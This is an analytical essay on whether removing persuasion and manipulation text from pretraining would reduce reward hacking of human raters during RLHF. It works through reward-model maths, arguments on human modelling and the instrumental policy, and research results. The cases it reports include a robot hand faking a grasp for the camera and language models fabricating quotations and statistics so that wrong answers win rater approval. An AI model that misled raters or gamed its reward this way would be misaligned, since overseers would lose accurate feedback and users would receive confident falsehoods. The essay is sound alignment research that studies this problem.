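# Whether removing knowledge of persuasion and manipulation from training data would reduce rater exploitation

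## How models are trained on text and then on human ratings

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then train it further on ratings of its answers, and people give many of those ratings. Because people can misjudge answers, this second stage can reward wrong answers that win their approval. One proposed remedy is to remove text about persuasion and manipulation from the first stage's training data, so that the model learns less about how to win undeserved approval.

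### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors.

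Nobody needs to label or explain this text. People wrote most of it, so predicting it well takes some grasp of how people argue, flatter, sell things and change their minds. Pretraining therefore gives a model some kind of "human model", meaning whatever it has learned that lets it predict how people judge, feel and act.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as a web forum might. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Their work at OpenAI produced InstructGPT, and its recipe is still the standard way to explain the training that follows pretraining.

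### From ratings to an updated model

Suppose a user asks, "My landlord has kept my deposit. How long do I have to bring a claim?" Suppose also that the correct answer where they live is six years.

Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. They then trained the base model to imitate these answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts. The trained model answered each prompt in a larger set several times, and its answers varied because its output is partly random. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

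Human ranking is far too slow to guide every step of training, so the comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the score a rater would give. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

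The reward model's training loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The gap between two scores is the predicted log odds that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of one point means a 73% chance and a gap of two points means 88%. The formula has no term for whether either answer is true, so truth affects training only to the extent that raters noticed it.

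Finally the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. What the algorithm maximises is, in its simplest form,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the imitating model and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the one in training. The second term is a charge for drifting. It grows when the new model gives an answer much more probability than the old one did, and $\beta$ sets the price. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a model that chases the reward model's score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

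Judged by human ratings, the procedure works. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, its base model, about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The ratings are noisy, since two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

Feedback training is any training that makes highly rated answers more likely, whether the ratings come from people or from a model trained to predict them. Developers usually run it more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a process in which they keep updating the comparisons and the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers newer methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Much current training also relies on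 automated graders. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and another language model can judge answers, though it may have biases of its own. Developers still use human raters too. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

### How a wrong answer wins

In the landlord example, a rater sees two of the sampled answers. One reads, "You have two years from the end of the tenancy. After that the claim lapses." The other reads, "I think it is six years, but this can depend on how the courts class the claim, so it would be worth checking with a local advice service." The second answer is right, but the rater has two minutes, no legal training and no way to check, and picks the first because it sounds knowledgeable.

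The two minutes are realistic. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* relayed an Insider report that raters of Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, and that some were guessing. A later Guardian report, reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater of Google's Gemini models whose timer went from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Raters can also lack expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays TechCrunch, says Google told contract raters to stop skipping prompts outside their field. These are press accounts of one company's contractors, some of them second-hand, and conditions elsewhere may be better.

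One bad rating does little harm because the reward model averages over thousands, but habits that raters share do not average out. If most raters lean toward the confident answer when they cannot check, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the update makes confident answers more common, including wrong ones. This is rater exploitation, which means gaining higher ratings through raters' errors or weaknesses rather than through better answers. The model does not have to intend it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to training for human approval, which leaves any gap between what is good and what people rate as good open to exploitation.

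*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The first is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer, which careful experts without a time limit could establish. The second is the approval of ordinary raters who are short of time; in the paper's experiments, people had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The third is an automatic stand-in for that approval, usually a reward model, and it is the only reward the training algorithm uses. A model can exploit flaws in the stand-in, for example by producing gibberish that gets a high score, but a rater who reads the result will reject it. Rater exploitation is harder to catch because the rater approves as well. Wen and colleagues found it after ordinary feedback training that nobody had designed to produce it.

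In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone sways raters. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing raters the instructions. They then compared the factual errors that crowd workers marked with those that the researchers found in a carefully checked subset. Crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though the researchers note that causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assured.

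*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data and found that raters penalized hedging but did not favor emphatic wording. In direct comparisons, they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. This suggests that the six-year answer loses more because it says "I think" than because the two-year answer sounds bold.

Raters also have some reason to mark down hedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, so a rater with nothing else to go on does better by trusting the unhedged answer. But hedging is a weak clue. In the same paper, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

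Hedges can also make people less likely to approve a wrong answer, so if ratings reward acceptance, a model gains by dropping those hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), when experimenters attached hedges to exactly the wrong statements, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. This result rests on only 36 wrong statements, and the effect was not statistically significant when the system placed hedges using its own estimate of its uncertainty.

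### Persuasion, manipulation and what a model might have

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these hold up under the other person's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, so its target does not see how the influence operates.

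Akbulut and colleagues also require manipulation to be deliberate. That condition fits feedback training poorly, where a misleading style can develop simply because it scored well. The two-year answer misleads the rater whether or not the model has anything like a plan to mislead, so it counts under the broader definition.

A second distinction is between capability, what a model is able to do, and propensity, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skill and a low tendency to manipulate. In the paper's mathematical treatment, more capability never lowers the chance of succeeding at a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One propensity the paper measures is the willingness to make claims about things one does not know. A model with too much of it gives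 the two-year answer, and a model with too little will not answer at all.

Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and actions changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change, so the two need to be measured separately.

For the proposal to remove text, it helps to split capability once more, because a model might have any of the following without the others:

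- **Facts about human weaknesses.** The model can state that people tend to trust a confident speaker, as a psychology textbook would.
- **Skill in using them.** It can write a wrong answer about tenancy law that a hurried rater will accept. A person can have this skill without ever having read the textbook, and perhaps a model can too.
- **A tendency to use them.** It writes such answers when nobody has asked it to.

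Removing text about persuasion and manipulation from pretraining most directly reduces what a model knows about them. It may also weaken the model's skill at manipulation, if that skill came from the same text. The tendency to manipulate is harder to reduce this way, because feedback training can create it. *Relying on the Unreliable* gives a small example of feedback training changing how models behave. Base models used more hedging phrases than emphatic ones, while models that had been through feedback training used more emphatic phrases than hedging ones.

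### The question

Developers could remove the knowledge at two points. The first is before the model learns from the training text, when data filtering can remove chosen documents or tokens. Developers already filter data to cut duplicates and harmful content, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering can also remove examples containing dangerous knowledge.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a particular skill or piece of knowledge. Developers can do this without repeating pretraining, but a model that no longer shows a skill may still have it.

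If the raters and the feedback training stayed the same, would a model pretrained on less material about persuasion and manipulation exploit raters less, and what drawbacks would this have?

A clean test would pretrain two models of the same size on the same amount of text, but leave material about persuasion and manipulation out of one model's data. Both would then go through the same feedback training, with the same raters, instructions and time limits. Researchers would compare how often raters approve each model's wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured this on questions that both of their models got wrong, so that a difference in accuracy would not be mistaken for a difference in persuasiveness. Anything else the filtered model did worse would be a drawback of filtering.

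Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that had been through the same pretraining. Filtering the pretraining text would therefore change the reward model too, and may make it worse at predicting what raters will like. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to use the same reward model to train both the filtered and unfiltered language models. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, so the evidence for and against the proposal comes from related cases.

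Whether filtering reduces rater exploitation is a separate question from whether it makes a model less persuasive to the public. Akbulut and colleagues studied something close to the second question. Their participants talked with a model for at least five exchanges about public policy, money or health, then reported their beliefs and decided whether to commit real money. A rater reads an answer and scores it, often in minutes and on a subject of no personal interest. Much public persuasion may not depend on manipulation at all. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others in which the main factor was how many facts the model supplied. Filtering could leave that factor unchanged and still reduce rater exploitation. It could also make a model less persuasive to the public while raters kept scoring the confident two-year answer highly.

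## Why a model that knows less about people might exploit raters less

No experiment has directly tested whether removing knowledge of persuasion and manipulation would reduce rater exploitation, so the case for removing it rests on argument. Kumar and Garrabrant made an early version of this argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where they urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI systems that do not model people at all. Their arguments apply only partly to chatbots because they had in mind future systems with general, human-level abilities.

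### When a system can predict the check

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving something after a quick look. A system that models people learns about these procedures, and if it optimizes hard enough to satisfy them, it can do so without giving people what they want.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers are not sure that it is safe, so they first run it on invented city data. The designs seem reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to run the system on the real city should depend on whether it models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good, whereas a system that models people may have learned what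 planners approve of.

They give no numbers, but Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the system produces 200 designs, of which half are good, and good designs pass the developers' check 90% of the time. That makes 90 good designs that pass. If bad designs pass only 10% of the time, ten bad ones pass too, so a design that has passed is good with probability 90/100, or 90%. Now suppose the system knows what planners like, and its bad designs pass 60% of the time. Sixty bad designs pass, and the probability that a passing design is good falls to 90/150, or 60%. In general, if a share $s$ of designs is good, and good and bad designs pass at rates $a$ and $f$,

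$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,f}.$$

In the second case, half of the designs are still good, but passing the check is much weaker evidence that a design is good. The developers would have trouble noticing this, because the overall pass rate rises from 50% to 75%, which looks like progress.

The calculation holds $s$ fixed, which favors the proposal. People ride transit systems, so a designer who knows little about people will probably design worse ones. If removing the knowledge cut the share of good designs from one half to one in seven, then even if only 10% of bad designs passed, a design that passed would have only a 60% chance of being good, and the whole benefit would be lost.

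Kumar and Garrabrant say the audit loses its independence. They compare knowledge of people to past exam papers. If a student studies those papers instead of the material, the score increasingly reflects skill at passing tests rather than knowledge of the material.

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that avoiding human models does not make an audit fully independent. If developers repeatedly reject a flawed design, change the system and try again, they will tend to keep whichever version fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this because it happens slowly and outside the system's own training. They worry more about optimisation inside the training loop, where the system is tested against the human standard far more often.

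This distinction matters a great deal for chatbots, and it counts against the proposal. Feedback training scores the model's outputs with the reward model over and over. Removing material on persuasion and manipulation from the pretraining data would leave the model knowing less about raters at the start, but it would still have many chances to learn about them from its scores.

### How close modelling people is to manipulating them

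Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that modelling people makes bugs more dangerous. Suppose developers have a sound design for a safe system but make a mistake in building it. If the system has a good psychological model of people, it can infer which errors its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss, so it can much more easily hide what it is doing or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small fault could be enough to turn modelling into manipulation.

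By 2021 Garrabrant still thought the two were close in that sense, but he had come to care more about whether an overseer could tell them apart. He thought someone inspecting a system's internals might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but would find it far harder to distinguish reasoning about people to help them from reasoning about people to manipulate them. He therefore preferred to rule out both kinds of reasoning about people.

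A chatbot's developers cannot draw the line where Garrabrant does, between systems that reason about people and systems that don't, because a chatbot has to reason about people in almost every conversation, if only to work out what the user meant. If developers filtered out text about manipulation, they would still have to tell helpful reasoning about people from harmful reasoning. Garrabrant's version of the argument supports removing all knowledge of people, but gives little support to removing only some of it. He and Kumar also suggest in their original post that human modelling is something to do very well or not at all.

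### Making honesty the easier thing to learn

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, considered a related idea for a narrower purpose in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers might train a model on questions people can answer confidently, hoping it will then answer harder ones honestly. The model could do well in training by answering each question as truthfully as it can, which Christiano calls the intended policy. It could do equally well by predicting what a human would say and saying that. He calls this the instrumental policy, and also uses the term more generally for gaming whatever score the training uses.

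The two policies give the same answers wherever people are right. Suppose most people believe the limit in the landlord example is two years, when it is actually six. A model that has learned the true limit answers "six years" under the intended policy, but under the instrumental policy it answers "two years" anyway.

The policy that training finds depends partly on which policy is easier to learn. Predicting people is hard, but a model that can already do it can reuse that ability with little extra training. Mistakes in the training answers also favor predicting people, because a model that reproduces those mistakes fits the data better than one that answers honestly. If developers left information about people out of the training data, the model would have no such ability to reuse, and answering honestly might become easier to learn than predicting people.

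Christiano does not recommend hiding information about people from a model. He thinks some will inevitably leak through, since human artefacts show how their makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. Training might then produce something in between the two policies, using whatever the model has learned about people. He also thinks a model could reach the instrumental policy by learning to translate its own picture of the world into the one people have. Hiding cannot prevent this, because the training answers already contain enough information to learn the translation. The same applies to ratings, since every comparison gives the model information about raters and feedback training supplies thousands of comparisons.

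His broader objection is that hiding information is security through obscurity, which works only as long as a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a system that keeps getting better at inference. He would rather find methods that work even when the model understands people and its own training. He grants that hiding information defeats the specific arguments he had made for why honesty is hard to train. He says he might return to the idea if everything else failed, but that he is "not nearly that desperate yet".

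It would also be hard to check that the hiding had worked. A commenter under Christiano's post considered testing the model with an adversary that tries to extract the forbidden facts from it. The test is only informative if the adversary does not already know the facts, and any adversary able to ask good questions about people probably does. If the adversary has too little time or computing power to learn them, the model may be able to conceal what it knows.

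A further difficulty with removing knowledge of persuasion is that the instrumental policy needs very little of it. To predict that most people would say "two years", a model needs examples of what people say about tenancies. Those examples are in housing forums and advice columns, which a filter for manipulative text would not remove. Christiano's argument is about hiding information about people in general. Removing books on sales technique and propaganda would hide only a small part of that information, and perhaps not the part that matters most.

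### A system that knows only science

The extreme version of the idea is to leave information about people out of the training data altogether. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes STEM AI, a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also inspect the model's internal workings with transparency tools to make sure that it was not thinking about anything else. Hubinger, citing Kumar and Garrabrant, hopes that such a model would be far less able to trick people than one with a detailed understanding of human behaviour.

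He expects that, in the limit, the best such systems would have goals that put them at odds with people. He also points out that a model confined to its own subject might build other models that are not confined. Solving some scientific problems, such as protein folding, would be valuable enough to justify a narrow system. But he notes that STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that could not help with AI safety research, because its safety depends on never thinking about people, including how to align AI with them. It could therefore speed up technology without advancing that research.

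STEM AI would certainly stop rater exploitation, but mostly because a program can check proofs without human raters, rather than because the model knows less about people. A chatbot trained on filtered data would still have raters, and STEM AI provides no evidence on whether removing knowledge of persuasion and manipulation would make it exploit them less.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated these ideas with Garrabrant in 2021. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where the feedback comes from. A system that answers physics questions need not know much about people even if people train it. But Garrabrant persuaded him that a system takes in more information about people when they judge how it reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Shah guessed that this might multiply the information about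 people by ten for a physics system, though he said he had made the number up. For a system that does sales or marketing, it might add 1%, because the job is already about people.

On that view, a general chatbot is a poor candidate for having knowledge of persuasion removed. Users ask it to write apologies and cover letters, and to help them understand why a friend is angry, and raters reward the answers that handle people well. Even if the pretraining data contained nothing about persuasion, the model would learn a good deal about it from these tasks.

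Shah also replied that learning from people is a much easier way to get general reasoning. He accepted that a system can do well at one scientific problem without it, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But he thought the alternative for general scientific reasoning was something like rerunning evolution, and he would have bet against it. He also doubted that the protection would last. A science system only somewhat smarter than people might be safer if it knew little about them, but a far more capable one, if it had goals, would have reason to learn about them and could do so quickly. Garrabrant did not claim that the plan was likely to work, but he was pessimistic about the other plans too and wanted researchers to explore this one alongside them.

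Kumar and Garrabrant had already made part of Shah's argument when they wrote that even tasks that seem independent of people leak at least a little information about the human motives behind them. For example, a transit system is for human passengers, and a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They also thought that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained, as language models are, on text and video made by people.

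### How feedback training multiplies a habit

These arguments don't show how large the effect would be, but we can calculate its size, at least in an idealised case, because the training objective has an exact solution.

For a single prompt, feedback training maximises the score $r(y)$ minus the charge for drifting, whose price is $\beta$, averaged over all the answers the new model $\pi$ might give:

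$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is therefore the same for every answer:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \beta = \text{constant}.$$

Write this out for an exploitative answer $E$ and an honest answer $H$, subtract one from the other, and the constants disappear. With $D = r(E) - r(H)$ for the exploit's rating advantage,

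$$\frac{\pi(E)}{\pi(H)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(E)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(H)} \times e^{D/\beta}.$$

The final odds of the exploit are its starting odds multiplied by $e^{D/\beta}$. This is a standard result, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a full proof. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to analyse sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

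Removing knowledge of persuasion and manipulation from pretraining data could lower the starting odds of an exploitative answer, meaning the odds after the model has learned to imitate good answers but before feedback training. Suppose removal makes exploitative answers a hundred times rarer at that point, from 1% of answers to 0.01%. The table shows their share after feedback training, and includes a case in which removal makes them rarer still.

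| $D/\beta$ | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 0.01% | Starting rate 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 6 | 80% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 69% | 2% |

The hundredfold cut lowers the final exploitation rate from about 80% to 4% when $D/\beta$ is 6, but only from 99.6% to 69% when $D/\beta$ is 10.

The size of $D/\beta$ varies with the prompt and with the developer's choice of $\beta$, and it can be enormous. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) showed that with the weak penalties developers commonly use, the ideal solution tends to put almost all its probability on one kind of answer. The paper gives a penalty of 0.001 as an example. With that penalty, a rating advantage of 0.01 points makes $D/\beta$ equal to 10. Under the reward model's formula, raters would choose an exploit with that advantage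 over the honest answer 50.25% of the time, a preference no rater would notice. With an advantage of one point, $D/\beta$ would be 1,000, and no realistic amount of filtering could offset it.

At the other end, if the exploit and the honest answer score the same, $D$ is zero and, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If changes to pretraining had cut the exploit's relative odds a hundredfold, the full reduction would remain after training.

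$D$ can also be negative, in which case feedback training suppresses the bad answer on its own. Shapira and colleagues measured how often each case arises for sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

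They also tested whether this gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. Instead of retraining the model, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. So the sign of $D$ predicted the direction of the change, as the theory says it should, at least under this milder alternative to retraining.

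Making exploits rarer is much more effective when a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-rated one. If an answer with the exploit always gets the highest rating, the chance of choosing one from $N$ samples is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that any one sample contains the exploit. With 64 samples, the chance of choosing one is 47% if $p$ is 1% and 0.6% if $p$ is 0.01%.

Shapira and colleagues remark that the amplification effectively disappears when the old model almost never gives the bad answer, which is true when optimisation is mild. When the pressure is strong, an answer that starts at 0.01% can still end up at 69%, as the table shows. They allow for this, noting that a few rare answers with very high rewards can come to dominate.

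### Whether training ever tries the exploit

The formula describes where training would end up if optimization were perfect, but a real training run learns only from the answers the model happens to produce. If the model never produces the exploit, no rater or reward model can score it, so training cannot reinforce it.

If a model starts out producing the exploit in 1 of every 10,000 answers, it has a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 answers. If the starting rate is 1 in a million, the chance is 1%. The formula leaves out this benefit of rarity, which holds however large $D$ is. But developers can unintentionally cancel the benefit by training for longer. With a starting rate of 1 in a million, the chance rises to 63% if the model gives a million answers.

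Theorists use "coverage" to mean roughly how much probability a model already gives to the answers that training needs to find. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) treats it as a basic limit on how efficiently training can explore.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by varying the starting rate. They rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film. A model that produced the line 3.52% of the time at the start did so 99.9% of the time by the end. A smaller model went from 0.48% to 10%, and another from 0.31% to 0.71%. A fourth, which never produced the line at the start, never learned it.

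These models vary in size, which could partly explain their different results. But the researchers also trained each model beforehand to produce the line more often or to avoid it. When they raised the 0.31% model's starting rate to about 8%, the same feedback training took it to 92.5%. When they lowered the models' starting rates to zero, all of them stayed at zero.

Before training, the 0.31% model would produce the line about 31 times in 10,000 answers, so training had examples to reward, but the rate barely moved. With a weak penalty, the formula gives a rate close to 100%. Real training can therefore fall well short of the optimum when a behaviour starts out rare, so removing knowledge may protect raters more than the table suggests.

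The same paper also contains evidence against the proposal, because with enough guidance along the way, training taught behaviour that the model had hardly ever shown. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for getting near the line, the model that had started at 0.48% reached almost 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that began with 3.9% correct answers reached only 10.2% with all-or-nothing rewards, but 92.2% when another model scored its working and gave credit for each of five intermediate steps.

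Ratings look more like partial credit than like all-or-nothing rewards, because a reward model gives a score to every answer. A model could therefore arrive at the confident two-year answer even if it never produced that answer at the start. It might drop "I think" and score a little higher, then leave out the suggestion to consult an advice service and score higher again, and later add an exact-sounding rule about when the claim lapses. Each step is a small change from answers the model already gives, and none requires training on text about manipulation. Training might not go all the way, since Clay and colleagues designed their partial credit to lead to the target and nobody designs a reward model to lead to exploitation, but a model that never samples the finished exploit at the start is still less protected than it seems.

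Their suppressed models are also relevant to unlearning. On the mathematics problem, a model they had trained away from the right answer never recovered it under either kind of reward. With partial credit, its average score still climbed steadily to about 0.6, because it relearned some of the steps without reaching the answer. All these results come from one film line and one mathematics problem, with small models and automatic scoring, so they give little indication of how fast a chatbot would learn to exploit human raters.

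### Rarer exploits and weaker exploits

Removing this knowledge could reduce exploitation in two ways. It could make exploitative answers rarer before feedback training starts, or make them less effective, so that raters detect them more often and $D$ shrinks. Christiano's argument about what is easy for a model to learn mostly concerns the first. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument concerns the second, since it is about how often bad work passes.

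The second has a larger effect because the rating advantage, $D$, is in the exponent. With a starting rate of 1% and $D/\beta$ at 10, the final rate is 99.6%. Halving $D$ lowers the final rate to 60%, while making the exploit a hundred times rarer at the start lowers it only to 69%. If developers could choose, they would do better to remove whatever makes exploits convincing than whatever makes them common.

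These sums rest on three assumptions, all of them doubtful.

The first is that there are only two types of answer. Real exploits vary in strength, and the strongest have a disproportionate effect on the final rate of exploitation. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are exploitative, and that 99% of those are weak, with $D/\beta$ at 2, while the other 1% are strong, with $D/\beta$ at 10. After training, about 70% of answers are exploitative. Removing all the weak exploits before training, which make up 99% of the total, would lower the final rate only to 69%. Removing only the strong ones would lower it to 7%. A filter could therefore catch nearly all the bad text and make almost no difference to the final rate.

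The second assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Developers stop before then, and as the film line showed, early stopping favours behaviour that was common at the start. The table may therefore understate how well removal works in practice. But a filter that appears to work in a short training run could fail in a longer one.

The last assumption is that the rating gap between exploitative and honest answers, $D$, stays the same when removal makes exploits rarer. The gap also depends on how well the honest answers are rated. A model that understands people less well may write honest answers that are harder to follow or poorly suited to the reader, and raters will mark them down. It may also get more questions wrong, and then the honest alternative to a bluff is to admit that it doesn't know. If removal cut the starting rate from 1% to 0.01% but the gap widened so that $D/\beta$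 went from 6 to 10, the final rate would only fall from 80% to 69%, and most of the benefit would be lost. A reward model built from the same filtered text could also change the gap. It might miss a manipulative answer that raters would have caught, which would widen the gap, or fail to learn the raters' weaknesses, which would narrow it.

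## What documented cases of rater exploitation relied on

Removing knowledge of persuasion from training data would help most if exploits depend on that knowledge. If a model can find an exploit by trying things and keeping whatever scores well, filtering will at best slow it down. Researchers have described several exploits in enough detail to examine what each one relied on. None of these researchers filtered the pretraining text, so any conclusion about the effect of filtering is an inference.

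### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known early case, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), involved no language. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with the method that chatbot developers later adopted. A neural network with random starting weights controlled each robot. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that better matched a short description of the task, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the network. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

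When OpenAI announced the work in 2017, it also described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but had learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators, who saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, approved. OpenAI dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

The network controlling the hand had no model of people in any ordinary sense. It had not been trained on any text, and people influenced it only through scores. Probably, random movement sometimes put the hand in front of the object, evaluators mistook this for success, and the reward model learned to score such positions highly, so training put the hand there more often. A text filter would have had nothing to remove. Giving the evaluators a better view solved the problem.

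The robot hand example shows that a system can mislead raters while knowing only what it can learn from their scores. This is weaker evidence about chatbots. A robot hand has a limited range of positions, so random movement will soon put it in front of an object, but random strings of words won't produce a convincing false argument. A language model has to write well before training can select its most misleading answers, and it learns to write from text.

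Christiano and colleagues also reported a failure that any evaluator would have noticed. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The agent was exploiting gaps in an outdated reward model. Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevents this, but it helps much less with the robot hand, because evaluators approved of what the hand did.

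### Wrong answers that survive a three-minute check

The most direct evidence on language models and real raters comes from Wen and colleagues. In their reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small base model from Meta, to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. They then ran feedback training twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers.

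In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B had to solve hard algorithmic problems in Python. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers from the reading task, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after feedback training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

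| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the result. A few gullible evaluators do not explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the models' feedback training.

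In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after feedback training. Beforehand, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, the model defended one answer throughout, supported it with plausible quotations or statistics, and made reasoning errors that were harder to spot. One evaluator approved a wrong answer, commenting that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

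None of this requires specialist knowledge of human weaknesses. Students learn to keep to one side of a question and support it with figures, and a model can learn the same from essays, journalism and encyclopedias. A filter for manipulative text would leave nearly all of those sources in the training data. Even if the filter did weaken the skill, training the model to argue for its answers, as Wen and colleagues did before they introduced any reward, would restore some of it.

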